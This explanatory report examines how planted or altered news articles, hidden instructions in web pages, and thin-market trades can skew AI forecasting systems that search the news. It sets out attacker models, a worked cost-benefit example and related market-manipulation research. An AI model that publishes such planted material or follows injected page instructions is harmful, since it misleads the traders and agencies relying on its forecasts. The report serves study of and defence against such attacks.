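# Poisoned Sources and AI Forecasts: How Planted Information Manipulates Forecasting Systems That Search the News

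## How AI systems forecast from the news, and what it means to poison their sources

A retrieval-augmented forecasting system uses one or more language models (programs such as GPT and Claude, which learn from large bodies of text) to search for documents about a question, read them and return a probability or a number. The questions are about future events, such as an election, a share price a week from now or the next growth figure. The system's information environment is everything its search can reach, including news sites, press-release wires, forums, data feeds and market prices. Poisoning means placing false or altered documents in that environment so that the system reads them. An attacker does not need to break into anything, because much of the environment is open to anyone who can publish.

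### One question, from search to probability

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline that many later systems resemble. One question in its dataset, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May. SpaceX had its launch licence, but a frozen valve had just stopped the first attempt.

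The system begins by prompting a model to write search queries for the original question. In a separate prompt, it has the model split the question into smaller ones and write a query for each. For Starship, the smaller questions might cover the valve repair, the weather at the launch site and the terms of the licence. The system sends all the queries to two news search services. A cheaper model then reads the title and first 250 words of each article returned, rates its relevance, drops articles with low scores and summarises the rest.

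The forecasting model receives the 15 most relevant summaries along with the question, its background and the rules for settling it. Its instructions lay down an order of work: restate the question, argue for yes and for no, weigh the arguments, write down a first probability, then check it for overconfidence and against how often such things happen. Three forecasts come from GPT-4 under three versions of these instructions. Three more come from a copy of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on forecasts that beat the human crowd. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes, combines the six. (Starship left the pad on 20 April, and the question resolved yes.)

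No step in this sequence checks whether an article is true. The relevance rating filters out off-topic articles, but a false report written about this exact launch would be entirely on topic. Lu and Zhang (2026) tested a similar pipeline in *The Corroboration Illusion* and found that the rater scored their invented articles well above genuine ones.

Researchers grade probability forecasts with the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. For a forecast of 0.8:

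- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty, provided the forecaster cares only about the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

On 914 test questions, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the human crowd scored 0.149 (lower is better). GPT-4 without the further training scored 0.206 without news and 0.186 with it, so most of the system's improvement over GPT-4 alone came from reading the news.

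### The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system

Newer systems search far more. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten language-model agents research the question separately, each deciding after every result what to look up next. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, lists where they disagree, and runs its own searches to settle those points, for instance by finding a base rate or checking a claim. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the simple average of the ten forecasts.

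Because language models tend to hedge, a last step pushes the result away from 0.5 by multiplying its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by √3, which turns a forecast of 0.70 into 0.81. This helps when the agents' average is on the correct side of 0.5. But if a false article had raised that average from 0.40 to 0.60, the correction would enlarge the shift, moving the final forecast from 0.33 to 0.67.

The system from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is much simpler. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave Grok the question and three tools (a search of the social network X, a web search and a Python interpreter), then averaged eight forecasts. Anyone with an account can post on X, so the system's sources extend well beyond the news.

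Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt both systems from their published descriptions in order to attack them. They place both systems among the top entries on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Stadie also co-wrote the AIA report.

A small live test that Alur and colleagues ran in August 2025 shows how much such a system depends on search. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). Because the score without search is worse than answering 0.5 every time, an operator who worries about false articles can't simply turn search off.

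### How accurate they are, and who relies on them

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a harder set of questions from a busy prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106.

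In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, which it acknowledges is a weakness. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly criticizes this use of old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but its objection stands until the institute runs the new human round planned for autumn 2026.

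Many of these systems are given market prices, and it is also unclear how much they add to them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. AI systems have done better in contests against people. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, Hindustan Times reported on 5 September 2026 in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), the leading agents matched the prediction market Polymarket on 54 questions, but on about a quarter of the full question set, agents did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5.

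So the best systems are probably about as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but not reliably better than a heavily traded market. How they compare on conditional questions ("if this law passes, what happens to prices?") is still unsettled, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still expect top humans to do better on them.

That level of accuracy has attracted users. Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use its system when making trading decisions. Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector. A cofounder of Preseen, another forecasting company, said hedge funds were the quickest to buy.

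Some developers bet their own money. FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had grown 6% since June from a starting value of $100,000, according to the Hindustan Times, and one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These results may not be typical, because developers who lose money give fewer interviews. Most of the evidence on how the forecasts are used comes from sellers describing their customers. It shows that people act on them, but not how much money or policy the forecasts influence. Zhang and Stadie write that Bridgewater and xAI both run their systems in production, but this doesn't show whether Bridgewater trades on the output.

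Users typically see little of the evidence behind a forecast. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system read 16 websites within two minutes and, after five minutes, gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It also gave its reasons, but a user who wanted to check whether all 16 sites were trustworthy would have had to read them too.

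### Why tests use frozen archives

Testing a forecaster on live questions means waiting weeks or months for the answers. Most researchers instead backtest, which means they ask about events that are already over, pick a date before the outcome, and try to limit the system to information that was public by that date.

A live search makes that hard. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, with the system limited to news from before July. An ordinary query for an analysis of Google's stock can return an article that states the outcome, even though the search service was told to exclude anything that recent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how this temporal leakage happens. Publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars show today's headlines,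 and search engines often cannot tell when a page first appeared. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

Even the ranking of search results can leak information from after the date limit. For example, results for "jan 6" with a limit of 2020 lean towards American politics, an association that the search engine can only have learned later.

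Leakage makes a forecaster look better than it is. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information, and calculate that a pessimistic correction would move their score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. However, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, argues that no claim of parity with superforecasters has yet passed a test strict enough to rule out leakage or chance, though it credits the AIA report with the best attempt.

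A firmer remedy is to replace the web with an archive of documents frozen at a past date. Lu and Zhang assembled 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection of news pages. They dated each article by when the crawler fetched it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, also chose an offline collection after finding faults in the date filters of live search services. Wang and colleagues combine an archive with live search and use a model to screen every web page for later information. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

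A frozen archive also lets researchers study poisoning without exposing the public to false information. They can add one false article, ask the same question with and without it, and compare the answers. This setup is less realistic than a live search because the archives are small. Zhang and Stadie's contain 2,867 to 4,521 passages each, so an article competes with far fewer other passages than it would on the open web. Results on what a model does with an article it has read should therefore carry over to live systems better than results on how often a search finds the article.

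### What counts as poisoning

Retrieved sources can be poisoned in two main ways. A planted article is a news-like report of an invented event, published to move a forecast. For the Starship question, it might say that regulators had withdrawn the launch licence. A distorted article is a genuine one with a single fact changed, such as a report on the valve repair in which "days" has been changed to "weeks". In both cases the forecasting system works as designed, but the articles it retrieves contain false information.

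People can corrupt a forecast by other routes, and a defence that closes one of them may leave the rest open.

Training data poisoning happens much earlier. Someone plants false text on the web before a developer collects it, and the model learns the falsehood and can repeat it without searching. A mass of invented stories about failed maiden launches could teach a model too low a base rate for Starship. This method is far too slow to target a question that opens on 17 April and closes on 30 April.

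Hiding instructions in web pages, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, exploits a different weakness. Language models do not cleanly separate the material they read from the commands they follow, so a page about Starship might contain text, invisible to human visitors, that tells any model reading it to answer 5%. A filter can look for such commands, but a planted article contains none because it only reports something that never happened, and the model draws the conclusion itself.

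Trades can mislead a forecasting system without any false text. Someone who buys "no" contracts on Starship in a thinly traded market lowers the implied probability, and a system that treats the price as evidence lowers its forecast too. Several systems use prices as evidence. Cassi's system, as Bastani and colleagues describe it, compares its own forecast with the market price and lets a model reconsider when the two disagree strongly. The AIA Forecaster's score on market questions improved from 0.085 to 0.075 once it received the price, so ignoring prices can make forecasts less accurate. A planted article can also move the price by fooling human traders, and the price then reaches systems that never retrieved the article.

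A resolution source is the publication, dataset or instrument that settles how a question came out, so tampering with it changes the answer itself. One question from Wang and colleagues is whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, and the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. Someone who altered the figure in that release would turn a good forecast into a bad one after the fact, without influencing the forecaster.

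### The attacker who can only publish

Much of the earlier research on poisoned retrieval assumed a powerful attacker. Zhang and Stadie point out that attacks like PoisonedRAG, a well-known method for forcing wrong answers to factual questions, assume access to the search component or to the model that encodes its texts, and tune each passage against it. Recent work on forecasting assumes a much weaker, publish-only attacker.

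This attacker knows the question and can publish text. Prediction markets make their questions public, including the exact wording and deadline. The attacker cannot access the model, its instructions or the search tool, does not see the queries, and gets no feedback on whether the system found an article or treated it as true. Lu and Zhang's attacker may or may not know which model is in use. One of their experimental settings requires more knowledge, because they aim each article against the forecast the system gave without an attack, which an outsider would have to guess. Zhang and Stadie choose the attack's direction beforehand, which fits the definition more closely.

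The attacker can only write articles and put them where a crawler or search service will collect them before the forecast date. Zhang and Stadie list paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets, all of which commercial search services index alongside major publishers. Lu and Zhang add the attacker's own websites, content farms and platforms for user posts. Both pairs of researchers limit the articles to ordinary news prose, with no instructions to the model. Fraudsters used press releases to deceive human traders long before language models existed.

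An attacker of this kind may want to move the forecast in a chosen direction. The clearest success is when the forecast probability crosses 0.5, or when a predicted rise in a share price becomes a predicted fall. Smaller shifts also count, and Lu and Zhang note that a change of 0.2 in the probability can be valuable to someone who trades on it. If the system already gives the forecast the attacker wants, a planted article can keep genuine news from changing it.

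The other aim is to make the forecast unusable. Zhang and Stadie model this with two planted articles that support opposite directions. The attacker hopes the system will return a no call, a forecast too small in magnitude for its user to act on. The attacker then gains from the user's hesitation, whichever way the event turns out. In their tests, the models mostly still returned a confident forecast, but the attacker could no longer control its direction.

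## Economic theory: who gains from moving a forecast

Someone who plants a false report about Starship's launch licence may not care whether the rocket flies. They have what economists call an outside incentive, which means their gain depends on what is forecast or what the forecast causes, not on its accuracy.

The simplest way to gain from moving a forecast is to bet. An attacker who owns contracts that pay if the rocket stays on the ground can plant the report, wait for users of the forecast to start buying those contracts, and sell to them at the higher price. The report doesn't have to come true, because the attacker can sell before the question closes. The attacker can also bet on a related asset, such as shares in a company that needs the rocket to carry its satellites.

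A forecast can also trigger a decision worth far more than any bet on it. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) imagine that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a prediction market on the coming flu season and buys vaccine based on the market's forecast. A vaccine manufacturer could profit by trading honestly on what it knows, or it could push the forecast up to sell more doses. If the agency used an AI forecaster instead, the manufacturer could try to raise the forecast by planting invented reports of severe outbreaks.

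Sometimes the attacker wants publicity. A campaign whose candidate rises from 45% to 55% in a well-known forecast gets news coverage, and perhaps donations and votes. Chen and colleagues cite two studies of real election betting markets that describe this motive.

An attacker may also want to deprive a competitor of a forecast it relies on. A trading firm with good analysts benefits when a rival's system returns nothing the rival can act on. Zhang and Stadie's pair of contradictory articles had this aim.

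### When an attack pays

For an attacker who cares only about the average profit, an attack is worth attempting if:

benefit × chance of being read × chance the decision then changes > cost of publishing + expected penalty

The benefit is what the attacker earns if the user changes their decision. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting losses, including fines, legal bills and a damaged reputation.

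Here is an example with invented numbers. An attacker holds "no" contracts on a Starship launch with a fair value of 40 cents each. A fund that follows an AI forecaster would buy 100,000 of them at 48 cents if the forecaster's probability of a launch fell far enough, which would earn the attacker $8,000. The forecaster finds the planted article half the time, and when it does, there is a 40% chance that the fund buys. A press-release wire charges $500 to distribute the article, and there is a 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty.

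- expected gain: $8,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = $1,600
- expected cost: $500 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $1,000

The attack is slightly profitable. If the system found the article only a quarter of the time, the expected gain before costs would fall to $800 and the attacker would lose money on average.

The chance that the decision changes depends heavily on the starting forecast. If the fund buys "no" contracts whenever the forecast drops below 0.5, moving it from 0.52 to 0.48 earns the attacker $8,000, but moving it from 0.95 to 0.65 earns nothing. Attackers therefore have a reason to pick questions with forecasts near the threshold, where a small change is enough and is less likely to make anyone suspicious.

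Writing the article adds very little to the cost. Zhang and Stadie note that a single prompt can generate even a set of articles covering the same invented event from different angles. The remaining costs are distribution fees and the expected penalty, which varies enormously between attackers. A listed company has a lot to lose, while an anonymous group in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign investigators may have almost nothing to lose. A government trying to mislead another government may not need the attack to make money.

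The gain also grows with the number of people who act on the same system's forecasts. If ten funds follow it and each would buy the same quantity, the benefit rises to $80,000 while the article still costs $500. The attack would then be profitable even if the system had only a 5% chance of finding the article ($80,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 = $1,600). Larger profits attract more investigators, so the expected penalty would also rise. But at the original 50% chance of the system finding the article, the expected penalty would have to rise from $500 to more than $15,500 to make the attack unprofitable.

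If the ten funds used ten different systems, each equally likely to read and follow the article, the attacker's average gain would be the same, but the funds would no longer act together. Each fund in the example buys with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If all ten follow one forecast under the same rule, the chance that they all buy at once is 20%. If they use ten systems, each misled or not independently of the others, the chance that at least five funds buy is about 3%. A shared system is therefore especially attractive to an attacker who needs many funds to trade at once, for example to start a sell-off. The attacker also has only one system to study.

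### What a proper scoring rule leaves unprotected

Economists call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because it rewards honest reporting. But if a planted article has already misled a forecaster, the rule still gives the forecaster an incentive to report that wrong belief honestly.

Suppose the true chance of a launch is 0.7 and a planted article lowers the forecaster's belief to 0.3. The forecaster's best report is now 0.3, and it expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 (lower is better). Without the article it would have reported 0.7 and also expected 0.21, so it can't tell from its expected score that it has been misled. Given the true chance of 0.7, its expected score is actually (0.3 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.37.

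A developer could use scores to train a system to distrust some sources, but this would work only if the training questions came with planted articles. Ordinary news archives probably contain very few articles invented to mislead a forecaster on the exact question it is answering.

Scoring rules also have no effect on an attacker who only publishes material and never submits a forecast, because they reward and punish only forecasters. Economists have designed better payment rules for forecasters with bad motives, but those rules also affect only the people they pay.

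### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Suppose a manager pays an employee by the Brier score, on which lower is better, for predicting whether a project will finish on time. The employee believes the chance is 0.6 and expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the employee secretly sabotages the project so that the chance falls to 0.05, the expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The scoring rule therefore gives the employee a reason to sabotage the project, even though it still rewards an honest report.

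In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for rules without this flaw. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no reason to take actions that harm the principal, the person who asked for the forecast. They also characterize all proper scoring rules with this property.

It's easy to build one for the manager. When the employee reports a probability *p*, the manager pays 2*p* − *p*² if the project finishes on time and charges *p*² if it doesn't. An employee who believes the chance is *q* expects 2*pq* − *p*². This is largest when *p* = *q*, so the employee does best by reporting honestly. Expected pay is then *q*², which rises with the chance of success. Sabotage that lowered the chance from 60% to 5% would cut expected pay from 0.36 to 0.0025.

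The basic model assumes that the principal's preferences are known, and its protection is expensive. Shi and colleagues show that a principal-aligned mechanism for *n* forecasters can, in the worst case, cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as an ordinary one, intuitively because each forecaster needs a separate stake in success.

Traders can have the same power over outcomes. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two players who trade in a market and then take part in a vote that determines what their trades pay. The model also allows for people who influence the outcome but never trade, such as the many voters who don't take part in an election market.

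A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, even without sabotage. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast that makes people buy goods early, which pushes prices up. It shows that when an event's true probability depends on the forecast the public has seen, strictly proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

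In a hypothetical example, alarming forecasts make a bank run more likely, and a forecast of *p* leads to a run with probability φ(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, because φ(0.5) = 0.5, and its expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.9 raises the chance of a run to 0.82, and its expected score is (0.9 − 0.82)² + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.154. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore scores better by frightening depositors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also constructs a class of scoring rules that removes this incentive.

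Suppose the forecaster is honest but an attacker plants a report of hidden losses at the bank, and the report moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. The attack improves the system's expected score. An operator who looked for poisoning by comparing forecasts with outcomes would probably conclude that the system was working unusually well.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this field in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction stable if it is still the best one after the world has responded to it. They proved that repeatedly retraining on new data leads to a stable prediction when people react weakly enough to the predictions and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards around a single best answer).

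The bank example is similar. If the system keeps revising its forecast to match the reaction, the forecast falls from 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.756, then about 0.705, and eventually returns to 0.5. So the effect of a planted article could wear off if the system updates often and depositors calm down when it does, but a bank run might be over before then.

### When the forecast chooses the action

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) points out that prediction markets and ordinary scoring rules don't account for what the user does with the forecast. Decision markets model that choice. The user asks for a forecast under each possible action, picks an action, and scores only the forecasts for the action taken.

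In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a project manager who must hire developer A or developer B. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and voids the market for A, so the expert earns nothing for improving the forecast of A. But if the expert pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert collects the reward for the better forecast. The expert has no preference between the developers and misleads the manager only to earn that reward.

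Othman and Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 for a user who always takes the action with the best forecast. They found that no scoring rule gives an expert a strict incentive to report every conditional probability honestly. A rule can still lead a single expert to identify the best action honestly, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a market with several experts.

Chen and colleagues show that restoring full honesty requires the user to give every action some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts are. The scoring rule then divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the manager hires the favourite with probability 0.95 and the other developer with probability 0.05, scores for the unlikely hire are multiplied by 20. The probability and the multiplier cancel for either hire (0.05 × 20 = 1), so experts can't raise their expected score by influencing the choice.

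The theorem requires the manager to sometimes hire the worse developer on purpose. As the probability of doing so approaches zero, the possible payout to the experts grows without limit. The theorem also assumes that experts are risk-neutral, treat each report as if it were their only one, and have no outside payoffs, so it doesn't cover an expert whose brother is developer A.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* offers a way to avoid the random choice. A single forecaster that wants to be accurate has a reason to steer the user towards predictable actions. That reason disappears if several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one can gain only what another loses. This could suit a system of several AI forecasters, but it wouldn't help if they all followed the same planted article, because they would agree on the false forecast.

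The missing counterfactual can also hide an attack. Suppose a planted article about a failed project lowers the forecast for B. The manager hires A and never finds out how B would have done, so nobody scores the poisoned forecast. The same is true when a government asks an AI system what would happen under each of two proposed laws and passes only one.

### What happens when traders know someone has a stake

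Chen and colleagues ask whether a market can still collect everyone's information when traders have outside incentives, as in their vaccine example. In their model, two risk-neutral traders with different private information trade once each, first Alice and then Bob. Alice also gets an outside payoff that rises with the final market price, and Bob knows this.

The market pays by a logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability from *p* to *p*′ receives ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, multiplied by a constant that sets the size of the market.

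Alice wants a high price whether her evidence of a bad flu season is strong or weak, so Bob has reason to distrust an ordinary rise. If her evidence is strong, she can push the price above her own estimate, so high that she would lose too much on the trade if her evidence were weak. Bob can then tell that her evidence is strong, and the final price reflects both traders' information. Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's model, in which job applicants use costly education to prove their ability.

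The equilibrium that reveals everything exists only under a particular condition on the traders' initial information and the size of the outside payoff. Even then, there are other equilibria in which Alice makes the same trade whatever her evidence, so Bob learns nothing from it. If Bob isn't sure whether Alice has an outside incentive, and the incentive would be large, the equilibrium that reveals everything no longer exists.

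The good outcome depends on false trades costing money, and on larger distortions costing more. Suppose the constant is $10,000 and Alice believes the chance of a severe season is 0.3. Setting the price at 0.6 instead of 0.3 costs her an expected 10,000 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4)], or about $1,840. Setting it at 0.9 costs about $10,330. But a press-release wire charges the same for a wild invention as for a small exaggeration, so publishing an article is no evidence that its author is sincere. The system that reads the article also has less information than Bob, because it may not be able to identify who wrote it or whether anyone gains from it.

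### Could manipulators make forecasts better?

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed decision markets, has argued for years that manipulation can make prediction markets more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a standard model of trading. This trader cares about profit but also wants the price to be close to a target that other traders don't know. The further the price is from the target, the more the manipulator minds.

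Suppose a manipulator pushes the price of a contract worth 60 cents up to 75 cents. Anyone who knows its real value can sell at 75 and expect to make 15 cents, so the manipulator is effectively paying other people to correct the price.

The underlying model comes from Albert Kyle's 1985 work on insider trading. In the simplest version, a single informed trader earns an expected profit of ½ × σ<sub>v</sub> × σ<sub>u</sub>, where σ<sub>v</sub> is the uncertainty about the asset's value and σ<sub>u</sub> is the amount of noise trading, meaning trading unrelated to that value. Doubling the noise trading doubles the informed trader's profit but doesn't make the price less accurate, because the informed trader also trades twice as much. If finding information costs money, the higher profit pays for more of it, which can make the price more accurate.

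Hanson and Oprea find that a manipulator's unpredictable trades have this effect. The predictable part does no harm, because if everyone expects the vaccine manufacturer to push the price up by 5 cents, they subtract 5 cents. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral and can choose how much effort to spend on information. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* adds the practical conditions that the market uses real money, almost anyone can join it, and the manipulators' interest is widely known.

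Laboratory experiments give this theory some support. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanson and others gave half the traders an extra payment for higher prices. Those traders tried to raise prices, but the rest accepted trades at lower prices and accuracy didn't suffer. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues found that traders with a stake in outside observers' forecasts also tried to manipulate prices. Field tests of manipulation have had more varied results.

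Most of this protection disappears when the target is a single AI forecaster, because nobody can bet against it directly. Someone who knows that the Starship report is false might publish a denial, but nobody pays them for it. SpaceX would have its own reasons to deny the report, but for many questions no one has both the knowledge and a reason to speak. A trader could profit by betting against the system's users on a market, but this would affect the forecast only if the system read that market's price.

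In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator loses money to better-informed traders. Planting an article to move an AI forecast doesn't require taking such a losing position.

A system could discount expected manipulation, as Hanson and Oprea's traders do, but only if it suspected that manipulation was likely. Zhang and Stadie found that the models' written reasons rarely included doubts about whether the invented event was real. More planted articles also don't automatically bring in money for better fact-checking. An operator that keeps losing customers because of bad forecasts will eventually spend more on fact-checking, but only if the customers notice the errors, and too late for anyone who has already acted on the forecasts.

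A market whose traders rely on the same AI system is a harder case, because it does have counterparties. Suppose traders with 80% of the money follow a system whose forecast a planted article has moved from 0.60 to 0.30, while independent traders with the other 20% still believe the probability is 0.60. If the price is the money-weighted average of the two, which simplifies how real markets work, it falls to 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36. An independent trader can now pay 36 cents for a contract worth 60, so the reward in Hanson and Oprea's argument remains, and it is large.

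Traders who see that the price is wrong may not be able to buy enough to move it back. Risk-neutral traders would keep buying, but real people have limited savings and may not want to bet most of that money against 80% of the market. They may also doubt their own judgment, because if the AI system is usually right, heavy selling by its users looks like evidence that those users know something. Forecasters that read market prices could then treat the fall from 0.60 to 0.36 as confirmation of the planted article.

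Hanson and Oprea's correction therefore depends on how much independent knowledge traders have. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.184 for the best of their news-reading forecasters before any attack. Those forecasters used small models, and stronger systems come much closer to market prices, but the gap does suggest that traders knew things the models hadn't found in the news. The correction will weaken if traders start taking their forecasts from the same few systems as everyone else.

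## Field evidence from markets, polls and press releases

Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts that traders will correct a price that someone has pushed away from its proper value. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by making hundreds of random trades on a working prediction market and following the prices for up to 60 days. The trades contained no information, so in an efficient market their effect should have vanished.

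### Random trades in 817 markets

The experiment took place on Manifold, a platform where about 10,000 active users bet on questions that they mostly write and settle themselves. They bet in Mana, a currency they could not exchange for cash at the time but could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar.

A program takes the other side of each bet. In the simplest version, it holds *y* yes shares and *n* no shares and charges *n*/(*n* + *y*) for the next yes share. When someone buys yes shares, the program ends up with fewer yes shares and more no shares, while *y* × *n* stays constant, so the price rises. If the program starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 0.50, and a buyer can raise it to 0.55 by spending about 106 Mana, or just over a dollar.

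Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another and left the third alone. They excluded markets with fewer than 10 traders and markets where the move would have cost more than 200 Mana (about $2).

Immediately after these trades of a dollar or two, average prices in the raised and lowered groups were about 10 points apart. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The effect was still measurable at 60 days, but that estimate has a wide range of uncertainty (roughly 3 to 8 points), and the researchers added the 60-day measurement to their plan only after they saw how well the effect was lasting.

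Other traders undid more of the push in busier markets. The table shows how much of the original gap closed within a week. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Gap closed with the feature | Gap closed without it | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
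| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| At least the median total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

Only the result for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But the Metaculus result fits the researchers' model, in which how much of a manipulation fades depends on how much traders learn from the price. A trader who starts with belief π and sees price *p* moves to λ*p* + (1 − λ)π, where λ measures how much the trader trusts the price. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignore the price (λ = 0), about 40% of a 5-point push disappears. None of it disappears when λ is 1, because everyone adopts the manipulated price as their own belief. An independent forecast elsewhere gives traders a reason to keep λ low. Traders who rely on AI forecasters that read market prices would have a higher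 λ, perhaps without knowing it, and manipulated prices would probably last longer.

The main experiment used Mana, which isn't real money. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The initial 8-point gap between the two groups seemed to shrink faster than in the main experiment, though the sample is too small to be sure. Prices in the two groups still differed on the sixth day, the last with complete data.

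Neither experiment covers a market with millions of dollars in it. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports Kalshi's claim that one trader spent more than a million dollars backing Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi did that analysis itself and has an interest in showing that its markets are hard to manipulate.

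ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races have fewer than 100 participating wallets (trading accounts). It classifies 87% of these markets as open to manipulation because bettors have put in less than $10,000 or very few traders hold the positions.

A single small trade has a modest effect on an AI forecaster that reads market prices. A week after a 5-point push on Manifold, about 3.7 points remained on average. If a system gave the price half the weight in its forecast, the forecast would therefore move by about 1.9 points. That would matter mainly on questions where the forecast is already close to the threshold at which users act.

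### Attacks on election betting markets

Earlier studies mostly found that prices recovered much faster. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined two sudden falls in the price of a bet on George W. Bush's re-election on the betting site TradeSports. On 15 October 2004 the price dropped from 54 to 10 within about three minutes, and TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused it. Three minutes after the attack ended, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. The price had taken about 45 minutes to recover from the other fall, a 13-point drop in September.

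They also looked at election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives openly bet on their own candidates and newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the weeks before an election. Rivals often accused each other of betting to make a candidate look stronger. Prices did move after these suspicious bets, but they went back to near their earlier levels within days.

In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf made random investments on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The investments came to about 2% of trading volume, and prices typically recovered within a few hours. Iowa ran two markets tied to the same candidates' vote shares, so when the researchers attacked only one, traders could compare its price with the other's. The comparison may have helped them, just as a duplicate question on Metaculus seems to have helped traders on Manifold.

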